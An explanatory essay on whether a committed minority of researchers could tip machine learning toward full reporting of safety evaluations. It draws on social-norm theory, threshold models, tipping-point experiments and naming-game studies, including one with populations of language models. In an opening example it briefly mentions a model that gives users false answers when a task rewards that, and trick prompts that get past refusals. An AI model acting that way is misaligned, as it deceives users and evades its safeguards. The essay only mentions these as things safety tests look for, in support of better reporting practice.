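# Can a Committed Minority Make Safety-Evaluation Reporting the Norm in Machine Learning Research?

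## What is the reporting norm, and what would tipping it mean?

A safety evaluation tests whether a machine learning model can do or tends to do harmful things, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers who release a model can publish these tests in full, in part or not at all, and for most academic papers the choice is largely theirs. A reporting norm would exist if nearly everyone published them in full and thought that colleagues should too. A small group of researchers who always do so, whatever the rest of the field does, could conceivably establish that norm.

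Suppose two university groups submit papers to the same conference. Each has trained a language model that it plans to let anyone download, and the models are about equally good. The first group tested whether its model would help somebody grow a dangerous pathogen, whether simple trick prompts got past its refusals, and whether it gave users false answers when a task rewarded that. Its appendix describes all of these tests, including one in which the safeguards failed a third of the time. The second group reports only its model's score on a public benchmark, a standard set of harmful requests used for testing. The conference accepts both papers. The first group therefore spent several weeks on work that didn't affect the decision, and it gave unfriendly readers a failure to quote. Real research groups commonly face the same incentives.

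### What full reporting includes

Full reporting, as the first group did it, means publishing every safety evaluation the authors ran, with its methods, unfavourable results and limits, and stating what they withhold and why. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed checklist for one kind of test, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under this checklist, a report should explain what threat the test bears on and which scores would have ruled the concern in or out. It should give the number of questions, an example question with the model's answer, and who or what graded the answers. It should also identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active, since a model with its refusals switched off may score very differently. Finally, it should include the number of runs,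 the uncertainty in the score, and a human result for comparison or a reason for not having one.

The checklist covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, though its authors think it would extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity. Its criteria also assess only how a test is described, so a poor test that is described candidly would do well.

The hardest part of full reporting to verify is that a paper reports every test. Readers can check whether a paper describes a test properly, but they cannot check whether other tests were run and left out. McCaslin and colleagues mention one form of this omission, in which a report gives results only for a model with its safeguards on. This makes the model look safer than it may prove to be once somebody finds a way around them.

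Some details should stay private, because a precise account of how a model helped with a pathogen could also help an attacker. The same group recommends that developers leave such details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, would add a public log of what researchers withhold, why, who may see it and when they will reconsider. An author who needs to keep details private can therefore still report fully. Conversely, an author can comply in form only, by supplying the required section or ticking the required box while disclosing little of use. If the conference had required a safety section, the second group might have filled it with its one number.

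### Research papers and company reports

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, rather than in journals. Volunteer reviewers, many of them authors themselves, score each paper without seeing the authors' names, so a group with a long record of candid reporting gets no formal credit for it. By the time of review, authors have often posted a preprint, a free public copy of the paper, and those releasing a model may have put it on a hosting site the same day. A reviewer who notices that a safety test is missing may therefore be asking for it months after people began using the model.

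According to Navaie, mainstream AI researchers already follow, to a meaningful degree, standards such as shared benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and the release of code and data. But Navaie also argues that the rewards for novelty and quick publication still draw attention away from rare but severe failures.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release a model card or system card with a model, which describes its uses, tests and limits and which no reviewer can reject. The people who produce the card work to commercial deadlines and, as McCaslin and colleagues describe, under intense time pressure. The company may lose funding, recruits and customers if a rival launches first. But companies have also made public promises about testing, in their own safety policies and in voluntary commitments to the White House, and outsiders can hold them to those promises.

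A doctoral student has made no such promise and has no launch date. She fears rejection, or a reviewer who mistakes an honest failure rate for a weak result. A determined group of academics might change what reviewers expect of her without changing what any company does, so changes in papers and in system cards are best treated as separate events.

### Convention, social norm or public good problem

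How far a determined few could get depends on why people report or stay silent in the first place.

A convention is a behaviour that people follow because they benefit from doing what others do. Drivers in the United States keep to the right because everybody else does, and would be just as happy to keep to the left if that were the custom. The philosopher David Lewis analysed the idea in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats his account as arguably the received view. On Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, everyone conforms and expects the others to. They have roughly the same preferences, and if all but one person conforms, everyone wants that person to conform too. There must also be an alternative behaviour that they would feel the same way about if it had caught on instead. All of this has to be common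 knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A convention can last without police because people who deviate harm themselves, as a driver does by crashing on the wrong side of the road.

For the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, a social norm is a behaviour people prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it and think people ought to. She calls the belief about what others do an empirical expectation and the belief about what others think right a normative expectation. Club dues are an example. A member would rather keep her money, but she pays as long as she believes that most members pay and that most of them think members ought to. If she learns that nobody else pays, she stops, and others will accept that as a fair excuse. A convention requires only the empirical expectation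 and a preference for conforming when it holds. Informal sanctions such as gossip, ridicule and loss of reputation often back up a norm.

If one neighbour pays for the streetlight, she cannot stop the other from walking home under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives numbers for a radio station that also fit the streetlight. Suppose the light costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two neighbours. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays alone, she loses 50 and the other gains 100. Whatever the other does, each is better off not paying (100 beats 25, and 0 beats a loss of 50), so the street stays dark. This is a public good problem, in which an act benefits everyone, but whoever does it gives up more than she gains.

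Full reporting, as things stand, looks most like the streetlight. Governments, rival developers and users can all learn from a published safety test, and one reader's use of it takes nothing from the next. The author alone bears the net cost of reporting: what it costs in time, space, delay and bad news, minus what it earns. Nor does it pass as a convention in Lewis's sense, because an author with an ugly result, in a field where everyone else reported, would quite like to be the exception. (The *format* of a report is closer to a convention. Everyone gains if papers use the same benchmarks and the same template, and it matters less which ones.)

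The classification matters when somebody reports unconditionally. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes the game people are playing. Applied to one author and one colleague, her ranking of the outcomes from the author's point of view is as follows.

| Outcome | Rank without a norm | Rank with a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both report | 2nd | 1st |
| Colleague reports, author stays silent | 1st | 3rd |
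| Both stay silent | 3rd | 2nd |
| Author reports, colleague stays silent | 4th | 4th |

Without a norm, an author does better by staying silent, whatever the colleague does. In Bicchieri's account, knowing that the colleague will always report strengthens the temptation to stay silent. A group of unconditional reporters would then provide a benefit that everybody else gets without reporting. With a norm in place, the author does best by matching the colleague, so the same unconditional colleague becomes a reason to report. The difference is the penalty for silence, meaning what an author loses with reviewers, readers or employers by not reporting. This penalty moves staying silent while the colleague reports from first to third in the author's ranking of outcomes.

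Navaie describes AI laboratories' reluctance to adopt strict reporting on their own as a coordination problem, because the first to adopt takes on extra documentation and checking but gains nothing while competitors abstain. That label may be too hopeful, because a coordination problem in Lewis's sense requires that each laboratory want to report once the others do, and a laboratory with something to hide might not. Navaie proposes rules set by conferences, funders and regulators, which would change the incentives to report. This is a remedy for a public good problem.

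Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see that others expect and want them to conform will come to feel that they ought to, and will reproach those who don't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency. For reporting, the tendency might start with the format. Once most papers in an area include a standard safety appendix, a paper without one begins to look unfinished.

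### Thresholds and the committed minority

People also differ in what number or proportion of others must act before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) called this a person's threshold, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example is a crowd of 100 people close to rioting, but ten researchers are enough to show how thresholds work.

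Suppose Ana reports fully no matter what, so her threshold is 0. Ben will report once one colleague does, Chen once two do, and so on up to the tenth researcher, who waits for all nine others. Ana's report satisfies Ben, the two of them satisfy Chen, and eventually all ten report. If Ben instead waits for two colleagues, Ana reports and nobody follows her, even though the other nine thresholds are unchanged and the average has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

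Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A visitor to the second subfield would see one zealot and nine people who seem not to care about safety, and would be badly wrong about Ben. People inside the group can make the same mistake. Bicchieri describes cases of pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately dislikes a norm, sees everyone else following it and concludes that the others approve. A survey revealing people's true opinions may not be enough to stop them from following the norm, because they must also believe that the others will actually change.

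In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share r(t) of the group has joined by period t, the share in the next period is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the spread stops where F(r) = r. Ben's higher threshold left a gap in F just above Ana's, so the spread stopped there.

A committed minority consists of people who follow the new behaviour whatever others do. In Granovetter's terms, their thresholds are permanently 0, so an enthusiast who reports first but gives up after two rejections does not qualify. In the subfield where Ana was stuck, if the most reluctant of the ten researchers joined her unconditionally, two reporters would be enough for Ben and Chen, those four would bring in two more, and soon all ten would report. If every uncommitted researcher instead waited for five colleagues to report, four committed people would bring in no one else, and a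 fifth would be needed for all ten to report.

The tipping threshold, or critical mass, is the share of a population that must follow the new behaviour before the rest gain by switching, whether all at once or one after another. It was two in ten in one of these imaginary subfields and five in ten in the other. The often-quoted figure of 25 per cent comes from laboratory games in which players gained by matching each other, and the theory does not imply that it applies in other settings.

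An uncommitted author benefits from switching once the penalty for silence exceeds the net burden of reporting. If the penalty stays near zero however many colleagues report, she will never switch, and there is no tipping threshold. Even if the penalty grows, it will affect some authors more than others. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait longer before joining a strike than teachers who had it. By the same reasoning, a student looking for a first job should need to see more colleagues reporting before switching than a professor would.

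The model simplifies by allowing only two choices, while real papers report anything from nothing to everything. In its simplest form, it also assumes that each person responds to the field-wide total, while an author mostly sees papers in her own area.

### What would count as tipping

Tipping would be a fast, self-sustaining rise in full reporting among researchers who were not committed and whom nobody forced.

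A measure of tipping has to exclude committed researchers, who report whatever others do. If 5 researchers in 100 always report and a campaign recruits 10 more who are equally determined, the share who report triples, even though no ordinary author has found reporting worthwhile. The measure also has to exclude people who report under a mandate, which is a rule by which a conference, journal, funder or government makes reporting a condition of something authors want. A committed minority might successfully lobby for such a rule, and that could do more good than tipping would, but the resulting rise in reporting would be due to the rule rather than to tipping.

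Whether a norm has tipped quickly depends on how long the old one held. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms and conventions*, observe that an old norm typically lasts a long time and then gives way in a much shorter one, so a graph of the share of people following the new norm looks like an S. Official efforts to abolish footbinding in China began in 1665, but the practice was still usual in northern rural counties at the start of the twentieth century. It then disappeared over about thirty years from the 1910s. For a field with yearly conferences, a few years would be a reasonable standard. The S-curve alone is weak evidence of tipping, since conferences that adopted a mandate one after another could produce the same shape.

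The rise is self-sustaining if it would continue after the committed group stopped pushing, for instance because its prize money ran out or its leaders moved to other work. It would also have to continue as new authors enter machine learning each year, mostly without the habits of those already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a large band of thieves moving into an honest community. People stop expecting honesty from one another, and soon have no reason to be honest themselves.

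Finally, full reporting has to spread, because safety sections could become universal within a few years while containing almost no information, and counting section headings would make that look like success. Unfavourable results are a better sign. When researchers with no history of campaigning start to publish failure rates like the first group's one in three, they accept a disadvantage they could have avoided with an empty section.

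## Where does the figure of 25 per cent come from, and how far does it carry?

The figure comes from a 2018 study, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, in which strangers playing an online game earned money by giving a photograph the same name. Earlier evidence for tipping thresholds consisted of mathematical models and case studies, because nobody can set the size of a committed minority in a real society and watch what follows. Centola, Becker and colleagues created ten small artificial societies where they could do this.

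### The experiment

The researchers recruited 194 people over the web and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30 players, including the planted players described below. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face for the whole game. In each round, a player met a random partner online, and both typed a name for the face without seeing the other's answer. Each earned 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch, according to the researchers' *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), though nobody's total could fall below zero. Each player then saw the partner's answer and moved on to another random partner. Players did not know how many people were in the group and could not tell whether they had met a partner before.

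Players only had reason to care about matching their next partner, yet every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers treated a name as established once no more than two players were departing from it. The planted players, whom the researchers controlled and nobody else could recognise, then all began typing the same new name and kept typing it until the game ended. The researchers chose a new name, such as "Mary", that had often won in earlier, similar games, so it had no obvious disadvantage against the old one.

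The planted players made up between 15 and 35 per cent of a group. The ten groups were paired so that one group in each pair had less than 25 per cent planted and the other had 25 per cent or more. In the five groups below 25 per cent, ordinary players who tried the new name kept going back to the old one, and on average only 6 per cent used the new name in the last round. Where planted players made up 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players switched. At 31 per cent, all of them did. In one pair, the group that switched had just one more planted player than the group that didn't. In a group of 24, a sixth planted player raises the planted share by about four percentage points, from 21 to 25 per cent.

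Ten groups are enough to show that this game has a threshold, but not to locate it precisely. If the size of the committed minority had made no difference, so clean a split between the groups that changed and those that didn't would have come up about one time in a hundred. But the largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, and the researchers tested no sizes in between. The article's more exact figure of 24.3 per cent comes from a model.

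### How one player decides

In the model, a player remembers the names that her last M partners used and says whichever she heard most often. Suppose M is 12, and Priya has heard the old name, "Lucy", eight times and "Mary" four times. If her next partner is like the last twelve, saying "Lucy" gives her a two-thirds chance of gaining 10 cents and a one-third chance of losing 10, an average gain of 3.3 cents. Saying "Mary" would lose her 3.3 cents on average, so she says "Lucy". She would switch if seven of the twelve had said "Mary", and at six each she would choose at random.

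If a quarter of the group are planted and nobody has switched yet, Priya will hear "Mary" from about three partners in twelve, well short of the seven she needs to switch. But partners are matched at random, so at any moment about 3.4 per cent of ordinary players will, by chance, have heard "Mary" often enough to say it too. That raises the share of "Marys" from 25 per cent to about 27.6 per cent, and at that level about 5.4 per cent of ordinary players will have heard enough of them. The share keeps rising, slowly for a while and then very fast, until everybody says "Mary". With 21 per cent planted, the same arithmetic starts at 1.5 per cent of ordinary players and stalls at about 2 per cent, because each batch of converts produces a smaller one.

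Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, turned this reasoning into an exact formula. Let C be the committed share of the group and r the share of all spoken names that are new. Let Φ(r) be the chance that an ordinary player in such a group says the new name. This is the probability that more than half of M random draws are new, plus half the probability of an exact tie. The group stops changing where

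r = C + (1 − C)Φ(r).

When C is small, the equation has a solution at a low value of r, and the group stays there. Once C passes the threshold, the only solution is r = 1, where everyone uses the new name. Rearranging gives C = (r − Φ(r)) / (1 − Φ(r)), and the threshold is the highest value of this expression. For a memory of three, Φ(r) is 3r² − 2r³, the peak is at r = 1/4, and the threshold is exactly 1/9, or 11 per cent. For a memory of 12, the peak is near r = 0.32 and the threshold is 24.2 per cent. Centola and colleagues got the same figure by simulation in their supplement.

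The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much people remember. In the table below, the 31 per cent and the 50 per cent come from Wyse and Foxall, the 40 per cent comes from simulations by Centola and colleagues, and the other values follow from the formula. (Wyse and Foxall proved that an even memory length always gives the same threshold as the odd one just below it, which is why most of the lengths come in pairs.)

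| Partners remembered | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Any share above zero, given time |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 9 or 10 | 22% |
| 11 or 12 | 24% |
| 13 or 14 | 26% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | About 40% |
| No limit | 50% |

The researchers chose a memory length of 12 because it best reproduced players' choices. They first estimated it from earlier games on the same website, so they had their prediction before they ran the trials. This makes the match between prediction and results more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. In the new data, memory lengths from 9 to 13 did about equally well, predicting about 80 per cent of players' choices. Those lengths correspond to thresholds of 22 to 26 per cent.

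The sharp threshold also takes many rounds to appear. The simulations ran for 1,000 rounds, while the real games averaged 45. In simulations as short as the real games, a minority of between 25 and 30 per cent did not always win over all the other players, which is consistent with the real groups in which only some of the ordinary players had switched by the end.

### Why other models give other numbers

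Before this experiment, the best-known figure was 10 per cent. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, derived it from a version of the naming game, a standard model of how a shared word spreads. Each person carries a list of the names she currently accepts. In each conversation, a speaker says a random name from her list. If the listener's list has that name, both delete every other name from their lists. If it doesn't, the listener adds it. Committed people never change their lists. In a large population where anyone can talk to anyone, the threshold for the committed share is 9.8 per cent. About 65 per cent of the population go on accepting only the old name when the share is just below that threshold, but nobody does when it is just above.

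The models that put the threshold at 10 per cent get a lower figure than Centola's because people in them give way much faster. In those models, someone who knows only the old name drops it altogether after hearing the new one twice running. With 10 per cent committed, the chance of that is about one in a hundred. In Centola's model, a player with a memory of 12 needs to hear the new name from about seven partners in twelve, which has a chance of about three in ten thousand with the same committed share. The people in the experiment behaved more like the players in Centola's model, since minorities of up to 21 per cent failed to move them. Centola and colleagues say that their results do not agree with the 10 per cent models.

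In the naming game, the size of the population also affects the time needed to reach full agreement, but not the threshold. Above the threshold, this time grows with the logarithm of the population, so a group a thousand times larger takes only modestly longer. Below it, the time grows exponentially with the population, so a small group might still switch through a lucky run of conversations, but a large one practically never would.

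Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Minority Rules* (2011), a press release about this work, presented the result as a tipping point for the spread of ideas in general. It quoted Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, as saying, "Once that number grows above 10 percent, the idea spreads like flame," and then discussed the uprisings under way in Tunisia and Egypt. Xie and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself. They write that their model suits cases where changing one's mind requires little of people, or where people change without deliberating. They consider models like Granovetter's more appropriate where a new behaviour requires an investment, as both joining an uprising and spending several weeks on safety evaluations do.

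Much smaller figures have appeared since. In 2022, Iacopo Iacopini and colleagues published a version of the naming game in which several people can take part in the same conversation and do not always act on what they hear. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) count it among the main extensions of the model in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*. In this version, committed groups of under 3 per cent could overturn a convention across a wide range of settings, and in some cases 0.3 per cent was enough.

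Oddly, the threshold fell when people were more resistant to influence, probably because such people are slow to strike names off their lists. Someone who has picked up the new name keeps it even after hearing the old one again, and while she accepts both, she passes on the new one about half the time. In Centola's model, resistance takes the form of a long memory full of the old name, which raises the threshold. The effect of researchers' resistance therefore depends on the form it takes. A researcher who reports fully in some papers but not others, and is slow to settle on either practice, might be easy to win over in the end, but one who weighs up the last 25 papers she has seen would not be. Nobody has measured which kind is more common in machine learning.

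How often committed people speak can matter as much as how many there are. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, used a naming game in which only the listener revises her list, which lowers the threshold to 7 − 4√3, or about 7.2 per cent. They then let some people speak far more often than others. The threshold stayed at 7.2 per cent when the committed people were a random sample, but when they were the most talkative people, it fell to about 0.1 per cent in theory and 0.2 per cent in simulations of 10,000 people.

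That reduction looks dramatic mostly because it is measured in people rather than messages. Mistry and colleagues assumed a distribution of talkativeness in which the most active 0.1 per cent of people produce about 7 per cent of all messages, so the threshold has hardly moved as a share of messages. The equivalent for reporting would be the share of the papers that authors actually read, and a few prolific groups could account for much of that.

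Commitment can vary in strength. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on these models, gives thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent for naming games in which some committed people are firmer than others. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, describes a version in which commitment can weaken, or can strengthen through contact with people who agree. The firmer the commitment, the smaller the group needed, so a group of researchers who waver would have to be larger.

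Most of these changes to the model leave some kind of threshold in place. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two adjustable parameters and still found a critical size for the committed minority, above which agreement came quickly and below which it took exponentially long. It is therefore much safer to conclude that a tipping point exists than to give it a particular value.

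### Who meets whom

In the experiment anyone could meet anyone, whereas researchers mostly read and review work close to their own. Sparse contact alone makes little difference. When Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each dealt with only ten others, chosen at random, the threshold dropped a little but stayed above 20 per cent. Xie and colleagues likewise found a slightly lower threshold in sparse random networks. (Wyse and Foxall had expected the opposite, that limited contact would raise the threshold, but they did not simulate it.)

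Division into camps is a more serious obstacle. Mistry and colleagues ran their model on a real network of political blogs from the 2004 American election, which falls into two weakly connected communities, and found that the committed minority had more difficulty prevailing there. Machine learning is also clustered, and someone who works on image recognition may see few papers about the misuse of language models. A committed group concentrated in safety research could win over nearby researchers without reaching the rest of the field.

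A committed minority may need fewer members if they move between neighbourhoods. Shymanski and colleagues placed simulated people on grids and on networks with a few long-distance links. Ordinary people stayed where they were and copied the majority of what they had seen around them, while committed people could swap places with a neighbour. When the committed people stayed put, they needed to be about 25 per cent of the population. Even occasional movement cut that share roughly tenfold. The threshold rose with longer memories and fell with longer runs. When the committed people moved and the simulation ran long enough, the new behaviour nearly always took over.

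The agreement on 25 per cent is probably a coincidence. The people in this model follow a different rule, and Shymanski and colleagues place the threshold where half of the *whole* population, including the committed people, uses the new behaviour, averaged over many settings. Their movers also convert people by standing next to them, while a researcher who moves to a new subfield has to get papers accepted there before anyone sees her example.

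For a field of 10,000 researchers, the smallest effective group in these models ranges from about 10 people, if they are by far the most vocal, to 5,000, if everyone else has an unlimited memory. This range comes almost entirely from different assumptions about how people respond to one another.

### Populations of language models

The models above mostly treat the old and new behaviours as equally attractive, and Centola's team chose their new names to keep the contest even. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied uneven contests by having language models play a similar game. Each population had 24 or 48 copies of one model. Two copies at a time chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each copy could see a record of its last few rounds.

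When the populations started with no history, they did not choose the two letters equally often. Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs. Yet single copies with no history had shown no statistically significant preference for either letter. The bias came from how the copies reacted to experience. A copy of Llama 3.1 that had first played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. A copy that had first played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time.

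Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter, and added copies that always played the other. These are the numbers of committed copies it took to overturn each letter:

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
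| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed copies, but abandoned M only when ten of the 24 copies were committed. With Llama 2, overturning M took a committed majority of two-thirds of the population. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the weakest bias, settling on M in 26 of 40 runs, and it comes closest to the human result. Its copies could see five past rounds. For a memory of that length, Centola's rule gives a threshold of about 17 per cent, or four copies in 24, and the experiment required five.

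The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. They also say they do not treat language models as stand-ins for people. But the experiment shows, for at least one kind of population, that the threshold depends on the change being attempted and not just on the population. The same 24 players can be easy to move in one direction and very hard to move in the other. If silence about safety evaluations is the easier habit to fall into, ending it could take a much larger group than later bringing it back.

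### What the game leaves out

Centola and colleagues write that they do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value, and that other settings of their model would give other predictions. They note that the figure is consistent with studies of women in organisations, which had suggested that a minority of about 30 per cent could overturn established norms. This is weak support, because those studies proposed 30 per cent as a hypothesis rather than measuring it, and related work had speculated about figures closer to 40 per cent.

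The biggest difference between the experiment and research publishing is that the experiment's rules penalised a mismatch. An ordinary player lost 10 cents each time she used the old name with a planted player. With a quarter of the group planted, a player who kept using the old name lost money in about one round in four, and more often as others switched. Publishing has no such rule, and nothing in the experiment suggests that committed authors can create a penalty for not reporting safety evaluations simply by reporting their own.

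The players also learned immediately whether they had matched, and they had about 45 chances per game to adjust. An author might wait months for a single decision on a paper and be unable to tell whether her safety appendix affected it.

The committed players had nothing at stake. If they made up a quarter of a group, an ordinary volunteer who followed their script would at first have failed to match about three partners in four, losing an average of 5 cents a round until her earnings ran out. The experiment shows what people this stubborn can achieve, but it gives no evidence on how many would volunteer or how long they would keep going at their own expense.

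The researchers also did not plant anyone to defend the old name. Wyse and Foxall review models in which two committed groups support opposing positions. Groups of equal size prevent full agreement, and otherwise the larger one tends to win. Laboratories that will never publish unfavourable results, whatever their competitors do, are also a committed minority. If they make up a tenth of a field, the people who always report face committed opponents as well as the undecided.

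Finally, "Mary" was as good a name as "Lucy" once enough people used it, whereas full reporting takes weeks of work even when everyone does it. Centola and colleagues tested unequal options only in simulation, by having players value a match on the old name more highly. They concluded that minorities "only marginally larger" could still succeed. This is reasonable if the preference is slight. If a match on the old name is worth a tenth more, the calculated threshold rises from 24 per cent to about 29 per cent. But if it is worth twice as much, a player who remembers her last 12 interactions will not switch until her partners have used the new name in at least eight of them, and the threshold rises to about 43 per cent.

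## What happens to the threshold when the new behaviour is costly?

In the naming game, switching names took no extra effort. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, studied a case where the first people to change are heavily penalised. They put 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 small societies, and varied both the gain from changing and the penalty for standing out. In their game the new behaviour was eventually better for almost everyone, and a society could tip before half its members had switched. If full reporting leaves an author worse off even when everyone does it, as it may, the same calculation puts the threshold above half, unless colleagues penalise only those who don't report.

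### When the first to change pay the most

Each society had 20 players, except in one condition with ten. In every round the computer paired the players at random, and each chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, so every society settled on it. After that, each player who still preferred blue had a 10 per cent chance per round of permanently coming to prefer green. By the eighth round a majority typically preferred green, and by the last round nearly everybody did. The players knew this schedule, which rules out pluralistic ignorance as a reason for staying with blue.

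*Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), the researchers' first draft of the study, gives the payoffs. A player earned 30 units for choosing the colour she preferred and 20 for choosing the other. If her partner chose differently, she lost 4 units for every person in the society who had chosen the same colour as her partner, up to 19 × 4 = 76 units.

Suppose Dana now prefers green while the other 19 players still choose blue. Choosing green leaves her with 30 − 76 = −46 units, while choosing blue gives her 20. Switching first costs her 66 units, or about two dollars, in that round. If all 20 players switched to green together, each player who prefers green would earn 10 more units in every round from then on.

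The tipping threshold follows from comparing her two options. Let q be the share of the other players who choose green, b her gain from choosing the colour she prefers (here 10), and p the maximum penalty (here 76). If she chooses green, she has a 1 − q chance of meeting someone who chose blue, and the penalty is then p(1 − q), so she loses p(1 − q)² on average. If she chooses blue, she loses pq² on average. Green is the better choice when

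b > p(1 − q)² − pq² = p(1 − 2q),

which rearranges to

q > 0.5 − 0.5(b/p).

With b = 10 and p = 76, the threshold is 43 per cent, so Dana needs nine of the other 19 players to choose green before she gains by joining them. The researchers lowered the threshold in two ways. Raising the gain from 10 units to 30 lowered it to 30 per cent. Cutting the penalty to 1 unit per person lowered it to just under 24 per cent, which they give as 23.

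### What the societies did

These are the results in Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler's 2020 working paper of the same title:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
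| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Societies of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for instigators | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The published article may differ from the working paper by one society. In a VoxEU column about the published study, the researchers wrote that the poll and the public information together changed ten of 12 societies, but the working paper reports nine. The other results that can be compared agree. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021), a commentary on the published article, also reports that half the societies changed when instigators could earn a reward, and that faster feedback had no benefit.

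In the baseline societies, no more than a fifth of the players ever chose green at the same time, although by the end almost all of them preferred it and knew the others did too. The researchers explain this with a personal threshold for each player, which depends on how much she thinks her own example matters. If she believes that switching now will bring the general change forward by γ rounds, her threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)(b/p). She will go first only if this is zero or less.

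In the baseline, a player would go first only if she believed she could bring the change forward by at least 6.6 rounds. With the larger gain, 1.5 rounds would be enough, and with the smaller penalty, 0.9 rounds. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that players believed, on average, that they could bring it forward by 1.73 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.91. On those figures, fewer than one player in a hundred would go first in the baseline, but more than half of those who preferred green would do so in each of the easier conditions. Small changes in incentives can therefore have a large effect. In the simulations, change was almost certain when the tipping threshold was below 35 per cent, and its probability fell quickly to zero above that.

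This 35 per cent and the 25 per cent of Centola and colleagues measure different things. Centola's figure is the share of planted players needed to tip a population. Andreoni and colleagues planted nobody, and their simulations predict that players will bring about a change by themselves up to a tipping threshold of roughly 35 per cent. Some societies in their experiment changed even with a threshold of 43 per cent, mostly when something besides the payoffs encouraged them to move. A field with that threshold might tip if committed people made up part of the 43 per cent and willing volunteers made up the rest, but the experiment did not test how many committed people that would take.

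The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the four conditions that varied the threshold, the 96 per cent reported in the abstract. Part of this success comes from fitting the model to the same games. But the predictions were almost as accurate when the researchers estimated players' beliefs from half the conditions and predicted the rest. The model also classified all of Centola's groups correctly.

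The outcome did not depend on incentives alone, however. The opinion poll left every payoff unchanged, but five of six societies switched to green at a threshold where all six baseline societies had failed to. The poll took place in round 14, when about three-quarters of players preferred green. Players said which colour they would like others to choose, saw the totals, and then made their choices for that round. Since they already knew roughly how many people preferred green, the poll probably helped mainly by giving them a time to switch together. A poll of machine learning researchers could do the same only if most of them would rather work in a field where everyone reports, themselves included.

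Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because it quickly showed would-be instigators that they were alone. A public count of how many papers report their safety evaluations could discourage people in the same way while the number is low. Rewards had mixed effects. When the researchers promised a bonus to the four players who had held the winning colour longest, a group of instigators formed in each of the six societies, but in three of them it grew no further. The bonus had no effect on slightly less eager players, whose support was also necessary.

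The least encouraging result is that when societies set their own penalties, the average penalty rose over time, even though low penalties would have made change easy. Each player could choose whether a mismatched partner would lose 1, 4 or 7 units per person. Players who preferred green but were still choosing blue set penalties at least as high as those of players who preferred blue (3.12 against 2.74 on average, a difference that could be due to chance). Penalties discouraged the scattered early attempts at change that made everyone's earnings less predictable. Similarly, reviewers who would welcome full safety-evaluation reporting across the field might still mark down the occasional paper that includes it while the practice is still unusual.

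Instigators tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than other players. Even in societies that changed, most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout.

### If reporting costs more than it earns

Green paid a player at least 10 units more than blue once she preferred it and others had switched. An author who publishes a full account of her safety evaluations may get nothing comparable. If reporting has a net cost c, her gain from switching is negative, so b = −c and the threshold becomes

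0.5 + 0.5(c/p).

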